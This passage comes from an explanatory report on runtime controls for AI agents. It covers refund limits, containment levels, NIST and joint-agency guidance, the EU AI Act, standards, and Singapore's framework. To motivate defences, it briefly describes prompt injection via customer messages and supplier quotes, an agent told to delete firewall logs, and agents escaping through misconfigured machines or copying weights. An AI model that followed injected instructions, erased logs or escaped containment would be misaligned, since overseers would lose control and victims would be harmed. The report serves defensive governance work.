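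Some rules depend on the agent's path, meaning its earlier actions, as well as on the agent and the proposed call. For example, a rule might allow a $490 refund as an agent's first action but block the same refund as its third. The agent and the call are identical in both cases, so a rule based only on those two things must treat both refunds the same way. An instruction in the model's prompt does not work as either kind of rule, because nothing compares the proposed action with it.

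Kaptein and colleagues keep a short summary for each task, because storing and rereading the entire path would be slow for an agent that takes thousands of steps. The summary includes items such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the task and how many steps the agent has taken. Software updates it after each step. Rules that depend only on A, such as a check that nobody has altered the agent's definition since registration, need to run only once, before the task starts.

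If several rules apply, the decision point combines their results into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

**v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)**

Two rules that return 0.2 and 0.3 give a combined score of 0.44. The organisation then sets thresholds for three outcomes: let the action pass, pause to steer the agent or ask a person, or block the action and end the task. Kaptein and colleagues also propose that the organisation limit expected violations across all agents and maximise useful work within that limit, because an engine could avoid every violation by blocking all actions, but the agents would then get nothing done.

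The probabilities are the weakest part of this account. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so an action could be blocked even though no single rule gives it a high score. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so two rules that respond to the same fact will count it twice. Nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' paths to check whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. Kyvvu, the company of two of the paper's authors, instead treats the scores as measures of severity.

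Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that most rules organisations need are simpler. These rules return either 0 or 1, so the combined score is 1 if any rule fails and 0 otherwise. For such rules, the useful part of the theory is its list of inputs, from which a developer can see what information the decision point must have.

### A refund agent with two limits

Suppose a customer service agent may pay refunds of up to $500 each, and up to $1,000 in total per customer in one session. It proposes three refunds for the same customer.

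| Proposed refund | Limit of $500 per refund | Already paid | Total if paid | Limit of $1,000 per customer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | Pass | $0 | $450 | Pass | Paid |
| $480 | Pass | $450 | $930 | Pass | Paid |
| $490 | Pass | $930 | $1,420 | Fail | Blocked |

A permission list would allow all three, since the agent may use the refund tool. So would the limit on single refunds. Only the path rule blocks the third, and to apply it the decision point must keep:

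- an identifier for the session and one for the customer
- the total it has already allowed for that customer in that session
- any refunds it has approved that the payment system has not yet confirmed
- an identifier for each refund, so that a repeated request does not count twice

The unconfirmed refunds matter because calls can overlap. Suppose the agent has paid $450 and then proposes refunds of $480 and $490 at the same moment. If the decision point checks each against the old total, it calculates $930 and $940 and approves both, so the customer receives $1,420. To prevent this, the decision point has to check the total and reserve the new amount in a single operation that no other call can interrupt. If a payment fails, the decision point releases the reservation.

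The company also has to decide what happens to the third refund. The software could reduce it to $70, the amount left under the limit, but a customer who is owed $490 would be underpaid. Asking a supervisor makes more sense. Ending the whole task, which is Kaptein and colleagues' strictest outcome, might leave the customer without a reply.

Suppose two agents share the work and each has its own running total. The first pays $450 and $480, for a total of $930, and the second pays $490. Neither total exceeds $1,000, so every check passes and the customer again receives $1,420. Two agents could pay one customer up to $2,000 this way, and ten could pay up to $10,000.

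The solution is to store the total under the customer and the overall session rather than under the agent. An agent that delegates work must pass on the session's identifier, or the second agent's total will start from zero. MI9's sequence checker keeps a separate state machine for each agent, so a refund limit written as one of its rules would count each agent's refunds separately unless another part of the system added up the totals.

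A shared total can still fail as a control if updates arrive late. Kyvvu's product lets its copies of the shared state differ briefly, and Kaptein and colleagues say it may miss violations when many agents act at once. Stricter coordination makes calls wait for one another, but for refunds the delay should be short because only calls about the same customer have to wait.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

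Blocking the third refund does not reverse the first two. If a hidden instruction in a customer's message led the agent to issue them, the company also needs to contain the agent and try to recover $930.

The obvious response is to shut the agent down, but this can do harm of its own. Wang, Singhal and colleagues point out that a trading agent stopped halfway through its work may leave the bank exposed to losses that its next trade would have offset. MI9 therefore has four levels of containment:

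1. The agent continues under closer monitoring, and a person reviews its high-risk decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses certain tools, or gets versions that can only read data.
4. The agent runs in isolation, where tools return realistic answers but change nothing outside.

The first level would not count as containment on this reference's scale, since it mostly adds detection and gates. The fourth level lets investigators observe a suspicious agent safely, but the refund agent could then tell a real customer that a payment had gone through when it had not, so the company would also have to isolate the agent's messages.

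MI9 chooses a containment level partly from the agent's risk score. Assessors give the agent up to 12 points each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it remembers and carries over between sessions), then average the three. An agent with 9, 6 and 3 points averages 6 out of 12, a score of 0.5, which puts it in the second of four tiers. Agents in higher tiers face stronger containment for the same violation. MI9 can fully shut down an agent only for critical violations that the other levels have failed to control. Trying milder levels first suits a trading agent that has drifted from its task, but it is riskier for an agent that is leaking data, because the leak may finish while the software is still trying those levels.

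Withdrawing an agent's credentials is often the most direct way to contain it. Mandato's decision point checks for withdrawn authority on each call, so a withdrawal can take effect at the next call. Some services, however, keep accepting an access token until it expires. Withdrawal must also cover any agents to which the first agent has delegated work. Otherwise, a refund agent that has lost its payment tool could ask a second agent to make the payment. MI9 tracks delegations so it can withdraw permissions along the whole chain.

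Neither a shutdown nor a withdrawal reverses what an agent has already done. AARM divides effects into those that software can undo, those it cannot, and those that trigger further effects in other systems. A database can restore a deleted record if it kept a copy. A refund is harder to reverse, because taking the money back means charging the customer, who may object or have closed the account. In robotics, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* includes rollback and recovery in its control layer, but notes that a collision or a dropped object leaves a trace in the world, unlike a blocked message.

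Companies can use this division to decide where to put their gates. If an agent edits a document with a full version history, detecting a bad edit and restoring the earlier version may be enough. If an agent sends money or confidential data to an outsider, the company needs a gate.

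## What have NIST and other US agencies specified for agents?

US agencies have published several texts on agents since August 2025, but only two cover a wide range of runtime controls, and both are voluntary. CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) are two of the six agencies that wrote the joint guidance of May 2026. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and NIST issued practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to agents, but had not released a draft by late October.

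An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST left its earlier documents unchanged but adopted the new terms in current work. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the overlay project changed its short name from COSAiS to COSIS. The new terms do not imply more capable systems. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI agent" much as NIST had defined an AI agent in January.

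### Overlays for the security catalogue

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must draw on to protect their own systems. A *control overlay* is a selection of controls from such a catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The catalogue's least-privilege control, for example, applies to people and software of all kinds. An overlay for agents could specify how it applies to tool calls, such as whether an agent that may read supplier quotes should also be able to open the links in them.

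NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- Using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- Using a single AI agent
- Using several AI agents together
- Developing AI systems securely

NIST had not published either agent overlay when it updated the project page on 20 October 2026. The page offered an August 2025 concept paper that describes the five uses and a January 2026 annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST had asked for comments on the outline by 13 February to inform a first public draft, but the page did not list that draft. The overlay for predictive AI is therefore the furthest along, and a company that wants to use the catalogue for an agent has to work out for itself which controls apply to tool calls.

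A separate overlay for groups of agents makes sense because a limit that works for each agent can fail for the group. For example, two refund agents that keep separate totals can each stay under a limit but exceed it together. Even when finished, the overlays would cover only part of runtime governance, because NIST wants them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An agent that emails customer records to an outsider clearly breaches confidentiality, but it is harder to call it a security failure when an agent uses its proper access to buy twenty laptops nobody needs.

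### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched a broader programme on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the standards that industry develops. It also works with other agencies to maintain US leadership in international standards bodies.
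- **Community-led protocols.** NIST tries to remove barriers that stop agents and tools from different makers working together. The National Science Foundation funds open-source projects, including work on the security of agent protocols.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity to people and to one another. It also develops security evaluations that protocol designers can use and that help consumers compare products.

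The initiative does not fit any of the five levels because it is a plan of work and contains no controls. It also aims to promote the use of agents as much as to restrain them. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that adoption could suffer if people do not trust agents or if agents cannot work with other systems.

At the launch, NIST mainly asked for information. Companies could answer CAISI's questions about agent security until 9 March and comment on a paper about agent identity until 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about barriers to adoption in particular sectors. NIST promised research, guidelines and other results "in the months ahead", but gave no dates. Since NIST wants industry to lead on standards, this programme is unlikely to produce a binding rule that a payment agent must have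 a gate.

### Identity and authorisation

The identity paper comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which works with companies on practical security problems. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It is the "Initial Public Draft" that Koch cites, and it consists largely of questions. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, includes these:

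- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or last only for one task?
- How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
- How can it enforce least privilege when it may be unable to predict what the agent will do?
- Can permissions change when the agent's context changes?
- How can an agent prove that it has authority for an action?

The question about context matters most for runtime control. If permissions can change during a task, an agent could lose the right to send external email once it has read confidential data. Otherwise, the organisation needs another component to apply that rule.

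The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a November talk. The NCCoE plans to publish blog posts, an online resource hub and NIST publications, but so far the project has mainly produced blog posts.

In the first post, NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo used the public comments to identify shortcuts that companies take when they set up agents. The table lists these shortcuts and places the suggested remedies on the five levels.

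| Shortcut | Risk | Remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person shares a password with the agent | Nobody can tell who acted | Give the agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it | Record |
| The agent holds a long-lived key | Anyone who obtains the key can use it | Issue short-lived credentials with a narrow scope | Gate, and contain when they expire |
| The agent has broad access | It may use unexpected tools or delete data | Limit permissions to the task | Gate |
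| The agent runs under the user's local account | It can do whatever the user can | Run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with few permissions | Gate |
| The agent keeps asking for approval | People click "allow" without reading | Approve a plan of actions in advance | Gate |

If an employee gave the procurement agent their own password, the purchasing system would record the €18,000 order as the employee's, and an investigator would have trouble showing that the agent had placed it. An agent with its own identity would appear in the log under its own name, and an administrator could suspend it without locking out the employee.

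These remedies are easier to apply inside a company than on a public website. An online shop does not issue identities to its customers' agents, and may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password. NIST reports that standards for this situation are at an early stage. Inside a company, existing protocols such as OAuth 2.0 already support many of the recommended measures.

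Approving a plan in advance is the least certain remedy. The manager would not have to approve each search and quote request separately, but agents often change course during a task. An agent with a detailed plan will soon need to ask again, and a manager who approves a vague plan may approve actions without realising it.

Some commenters objected that identity is not enough. One pointed out that an agent can switch tools or delegate work after receiving permission, so each step can be authorised while the whole task drifts from what the person intended. Another, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, argued that software should check an agent's authority before each consequential action. Both describe a real gap, but better identification of agents would help close it. For example, a decision point cannot add up an agent's refunds unless it can identify the agent and whoever the agent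 is acting for.

On 27 October, NIST followed the August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026). Fisher and Galluzzo had said that the next post would cover principles for designing identity and authorisation that last. It is a blog post, so it is not binding and has less formal standing than a NIST guideline. Identity management contributes to several of the five levels but is rarely enough for any of them. A log needs a name for each action, a gate needs an identity to look up permissions, and an administrator needs to know which account to suspend.

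In September, NIST (2026) finalised its most settled text in this area, a set of guidelines on protecting access tokens, which programs present to one another in place of a password. The guidelines are not specifically about agents, but they are relevant because agents often carry such tokens between tools.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) first published the six agencies' guidance on 1 May. The guidance contains roughly a hundred recommendations for developers, vendors and operators, and many of them describe gates.

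The most demanding is that a central decision point should verify an agent's identity and permissions on each request. To show why, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that uses a third-party scheduling component:

1. The organisation gives the component broad access and checks its permissions only at start-up.
2. An attacker later takes over the component.
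3. The agent continues to rely on the earlier approval, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions.
4. The attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Checking each request again would not help if the decision point applied the same broad permissions every time. It could deny a request if someone had withdrawn the component's access, or if its rules took account of what the component was trying to do. The agencies therefore also recommend narrow permissions and barriers between agents.

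Several recommendations make stolen credentials less useful. Agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and should supply fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. They should also prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and any delegation it makes without approval should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. These measures do less against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still present valid credentials.

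The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest that several agents should agree before an action with moderate stakes is taken, and that a person should also approve actions with high stakes. Agreement between agents may provide less protection when they are built on the same model, since they can make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction.

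The agencies list system resets, deleting critical records and sending traffic out of the network as examples of actions that need a human checkpoint. Checking outbound traffic could produce a lot of requests. A procurement agent that contacts three suppliers for every order would need a person's attention each time, the kind of overuse Fisher and Galluzzo warn about. It would be more practical to approve a list of suppliers once and ask a person only about new ones.

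The agencies pay particular attention to logs. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because it has broad write access and nobody has restricted who may give it such an instruction. The agencies recommend two measures, either of which would have preserved the evidence: isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

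The agencies recommend containment measures throughout the guidance. An agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, resource limits should interrupt tasks that run too long, and high-risk agents should operate in separate domains so that a failure cannot spread. The agencies also advise organisations to practise detecting and recovering from a compromised agent. They do not specify how quickly a stop must take effect, so each organisation has to set its own target.

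The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations should give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never broad or unrestricted access. Many companies have presumably gone beyond this already by letting agents handle payments or customer records, and the detailed controls are most relevant to them. The agencies also say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, and that organisations should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until those methods improve.

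### The key practices of October 2026

NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote the October text for a narrower audience, mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The text is a finished first version, and following it is voluntary.

It deals with *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that break the operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas an ordinary cyber security incident targets an information system. The harm need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

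This definition does not count prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, which leaves out a large part of the problem for companies that use agents. The order could count as a control incident if the procurement agent ignored the €5,000 limit without being instructed to, but if it did so because a supplier had hidden an instruction in a quote, the agencies would treat the action as instructed. The May guidance is more helpful for companies worried about prompt injection.

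The technical recommendations are the most detailed part of the text for runtime control. The table gives the seven that describe particular mechanisms.

| Recommendation | Level |
|---|---|
| Limit access to information, systems and tools to what the task needs | Gate |
| Where possible, use infrastructure only once and restrict agents to intended channels of communication | Gate |
| Tell agents the scope of the task and any restrictions | Document |
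| Find and restrict ways for agents to persist or communicate without authorisation, especially by copying model weights or running a model unmonitored | Gate |
| Limit network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway | Gate and detect |
| Write a policy on how to respond to defined scenarios, and build systems to enforce it automatically | Document, then gate or contain |
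| Build ways to block, contain or terminate agent activity rapidly | Contain |

An *allowlist* is a list of the only destinations an agent may contact. For example, an agent taking a hacking test against three practice machines would have an allowlist containing only those machines. If the agent tries to reach an outside website, the gateway refuses the connection and alerts the monitoring team. Under the company's policy, one such attempt might pause the agent and a second might end the test. Software could then stop the agent and any others working with it, without waiting for someone to read the alert.

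This arrangement still depends on the list being correct. If one of the practice machines can reach the internet, the agent may get out through it. The agencies tell companies to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Ordinary office software does not search for gaps in its own permissions, so a company that reuses its existing security settings for a capable agent may be poorly protected.

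The agencies also recommend that people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before a company relies on them. They would allow AI systems to attempt this only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems.

Companies should also monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors. When an incident occurs, they should keep evidence, shut down undesired activity, and verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. That last step is easy to neglect when a company is under pressure to finish a training run.

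The text leaves important details to each company. It doesn't define "rapidly" with a number, and "where possible" lets a company go without an allowlist. Companies are supposed to define their own incident severity scales, while the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, two developers could report similar incidents very differently.

NIST's playbook directs companies to create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and supply information. Its ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026), in the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed", but these provisions show that it does not ignore them.

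Parnes's concern is still justified, because all of these steps depend on the company whose agent caused the harm. A voluntary text gives a victim no right to a warning, evidence or compensation. A reporting channel is also little help to a business that finds an intruder in its systems but does not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was.

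## What do ISO, Europe and Asia-Pacific governments require during operation?

Unlike the US texts on agents, the European Union's AI Act is law, but its main duties for AI systems in use do not apply until December 2027, and many office agents fall outside them. Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements, but those on logging and human oversight were still in draft in 2026. Singapore's government has given more detailed advice on controlling agents, though companies do not have to follow it.

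### Which agents does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The law firm Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* notes that the Commission considers agents already covered by the Act's existing definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes agents much as NIST does.

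An agent's legal duties therefore depend largely on its purpose. Most duties during operation apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some are part of products already subject to EU safety law. The rest are used in sensitive areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims would probably be high-risk. The procurement agent would probably not be, even if it could spend €18,000 without approval, because buying laptops is not on the list.

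The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) can give companies some help with borderline cases. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported on 19 May that the draft includes concrete examples and that the Commission will follow it with guidelines on compliance.

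Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks. Treating agents this way does little for runtime control, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that supply the models, which usually don't know which tools a customer will connect.

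Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule already applies to many ordinary agents. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, published by AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, explains that the rule does not cover an agent that communicates only with other machines. A salesperson may therefore be entitled to a notice if the procurement agent writes to them, but no notice is required if it negotiates only with the supplier's own agent. The rule does not limit what the agent can buy in either case.

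### When do the high-risk duties begin?

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and delayed them. It is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The Omnibus also expands the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

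The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain standards and guidance before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of this support, but the final law sets fixed dates that apply even if the standards are late.

The Act also exempts most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. This test is hard to apply to agents because companies modify them so often. Replacing the underlying model or adding a payment tool might count as a significant change, but a company could plausibly argue that either was a routine update.

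### What must a high-risk system do in operation?

The Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both. The table lists the main operational duties, all of which the Act states with the word "shall".

| Provision | Who must act | What the Act requires | Level |
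|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Record |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Provider | People overseeing the system can disregard, override or reverse its output | Gate or contain |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | They can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Contain |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Oversight goes to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Document |
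| Article 26(5) | Deployer | The deployer monitors the system and suspends its use if it may present a risk | Detect and contain |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Record |

According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the provider builds the control mechanisms and the deployer appoints people who can use them. Each duty depends on the other, since a stop function does not help if the only person on duty lacks the authority to use it.

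Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events relevant to purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in operation. For most systems it does not list those events, so the provider has some choice. The provider of an agent that decides benefit claims might log each final decision but not the database queries that led to it. An investigator would then know that the agent had rejected a claim but might be unable to find out that it had read the wrong person's file.

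#### Stopping a system and checking its actions

The European Commission's *Article 14* calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", its best-known provision for agents. A duty to build a stop function is different from a duty to check each action before it takes effect. Suppose a city has an agent assess 300 housing benefit claims overnight, and the agent misreads a rule and emails rejections to everyone. The stop function works as designed when an official notices the error in the morning and halts the agent within seconds, but 300 people have already received the wrong decision.

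A gate could have prevented this, but the Act does not expressly require one for benefit decisions. The first paragraph of *Article 14*, reproduced by humanoversaight, requires more generally that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use.

The general duty can still reasonably be read to require a gate, because Article 14 also makes oversight depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. If an agent can make hundreds of irreversible decisions while nobody is watching, approval before each decision may be the only effective oversight. A provider could reply that the Act requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and that sampling some decisions each morning is enough. Until regulators, courts or standards settle the point, a cautious provider would build the gate for decisions that are hard to reverse.

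Article 14(5) comes much closer to an express gate. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a camera system that matches faces against a watch list. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The text on Mishcon de Reya's site exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. The rule shows that EU legislators were able to require a check on individual actions, though they did so here for a narrow use.

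To reach the "safe state" in Article 14, the benefits agent's software would also have to finish or reverse any half-completed claim, or at least flag it for a person.

### How far have the European standards got?

Standards could settle many of these details. A *harmonised* standard is one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a high-risk system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. A company may choose another method but must then show that it works.

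The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these texts in a joint committee called JTC 21. The table shows four relevant projects.

| Project | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft open to comments from national bodies, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft dated September 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft open to comments from national bodies, May 2026 |
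| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, at international level | Final draft, spring 2026 |

JTC 21 is also working on cybersecurity specifications for AI, under the number prEN 18282.

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), applies to AI systems in any sector and is not specific to agents. It requires identifying which events to log, protecting and retaining the logs, and continually reassessing the choice of events. Its categories include events that help explain hazardous situations, those that may indicate a substantial modification, and those that help a deployer monitor the system.

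Continual reassessment is probably the most useful of these requirements for agents. If a provider gives a benefits agent the power to stop payments, a log designed when the agent only drafted letters will miss the most important new events. A provider that reassesses its list would have a reason to log every payment the agent stops.

According to its cover, the draft is not yet a European standard and may change without notice. It also relies on other unfinished texts, including CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the international logging standard.

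The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, comes from SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) treats the international and European logging texts as complementary, with the technical foundations built at international level and the European text serving the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an entry from late 2025, gave 14 June 2027 as the European publication date, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply. That would leave providers little time to redesign their logs, although they can start from the drafts.

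The standard on human oversight is less advanced. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), registered the project as approved on 11 March, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft dated September. The project covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, so it is the most obvious place to explain when a stop function is enough and when a person should approve individual actions. If it leaves that choice entirely to providers, two benefits agents could meet the same standard with very different levels of control.

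### ISO, IEEE and ETSI

Some international standards on agents mainly define shared terms. ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard from 2022, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve goals. This definition predates most of today's agents, is broad enough to include a thermostat-like controller, and contains no requirement that an auditor could test.

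ISO/IEC TS 8200, which SC 42 published in 2024, is closer to runtime control because it covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes between a system and a person. The engineering association IEEE has approved project P3394 on a common interface for agents built on language models. A shared interface could make calls easier to intercept, but it would not limit what agents may do.

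The international logging standard should be easier to test, because an auditor could trigger an event and check whether the system recorded it. The auditor would need a different standard to test whether the system held an €18,000 purchase for approval.

ETSI, a European body that mainly writes telecommunications standards, has already finished a standard on AI security. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, sets minimum requirements for the whole life of an AI system. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard of its kind. The standard developed from an April 2025 specification with 13 principles and 72 trackable requirements, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025). One principle, listed in UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security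 of AI*, is to enable human responsibility for AI systems.

The UK government's 2025 code of practice, which ETSI used as a starting point, has two provisions that matter for agents: operators "shall" log system and user actions, and developers and operators "shall" give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The second is a version of least privilege and would weigh against giving a procurement agent write access to payroll.

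Requirements marked "shall" in a voluntary standard bind only those who choose to follow it or accept it in a contract. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for EN 304 223, lists no related EU directive or regulation. A company that follows the standard may be better protected, but it does not necessarily meet the AI Act's security requirements.

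### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has published the region's most detailed government advice on running agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The minister Josephine Teo launched the first version at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June.

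The framework is voluntary, and its wording is often tentative. The table gives the verb that introduces each of its main operational measures.

| Measure | IMDA's wording | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Require human approval at significant checkpoints | "should" | Gate |
| Monitor and log agents after deployment, with failsafe mechanisms | "should" | Record, detect and contain |
| Give agents only the tools and data they need | "should consider" | Gate |
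| Give each agent a unique identity that others can verify | "should consider" | Record |
| Make logs of failures impossible to delete | "can consider" | Record |
| Deny actions when the approval system fails | "can" | Gate |
| Pause an agent after a high-priority alert | "might require" | Contain |

IMDA uses some of its weakest wording for measures that would stop an agent when something goes wrong. A company could follow most of the advice and still let purchases through whenever the approval service was down. Version 1.5 added denial by default. IMDA's January list of supporting measures for human oversight included alerts and anomaly detection but not denial by default.

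Version 1.5 also more clearly favors software controls over instructions to the model, especially where the risk is high. IMDA recommends access controls to block calls to tools an agent should not use, and workflows with a built-in order of steps when an agent must follow a fixed procedure. Instructions and model-based checks remain useful for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content.

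IMDA's advice on approval is more practical than the AI Act's. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. IMDA suggests measuring it by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. A manager who approves every purchase in two seconds is probably not reading the requests. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret because the agent may be making good requests. A company could check whether reviewers are paying attention by including a few test orders that a careful reviewer should refuse.

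Permissions should normally expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and an agent should not be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, an employee who can approve purchases only up to €5,000 could not have an agent buy €18,000 worth of laptops. As with the refunds, the company would also need a limit on total spending.

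#### What the companies in the framework do

The framework includes case studies that companies contributed. They describe what the companies have built or plan to build, but are not independent evidence that the controls work.

Dayos, a business software company, sorts internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether the company can reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step:

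- About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, go to an agent without a human engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- About 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts on its diagnosis.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

The structure is sensible, but the first group looks too broad. Dayos treats every action in it as reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that an agent granted by mistake, but cannot retrieve data that someone copied in the meantime. A fortnightly audit of a sample could miss the mistake for weeks.

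Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses a stricter control for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Protected hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential does not allow. The hardware also keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, so a hidden instruction cannot make the agent reveal them. The limit on the total would not catch an error that underpaid one employee and overpaid another by the same amount.

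Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a system command can last for a whole project. To reduce the risk of such lasting permission, CodeBuddy requires new approval if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. For example, if a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent then adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, the developer may have to approve the new version.

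The drug company MSD reports that it is adding a runtime enforcement layer at its AI gateway and will finish the layer before enabling its agents' highest levels of autonomy. By default, agents inside other vendors' products may act only within those products. This restriction is blunt but suits a company that cannot inspect how a vendor's agent makes decisions.

#### Agents in finance

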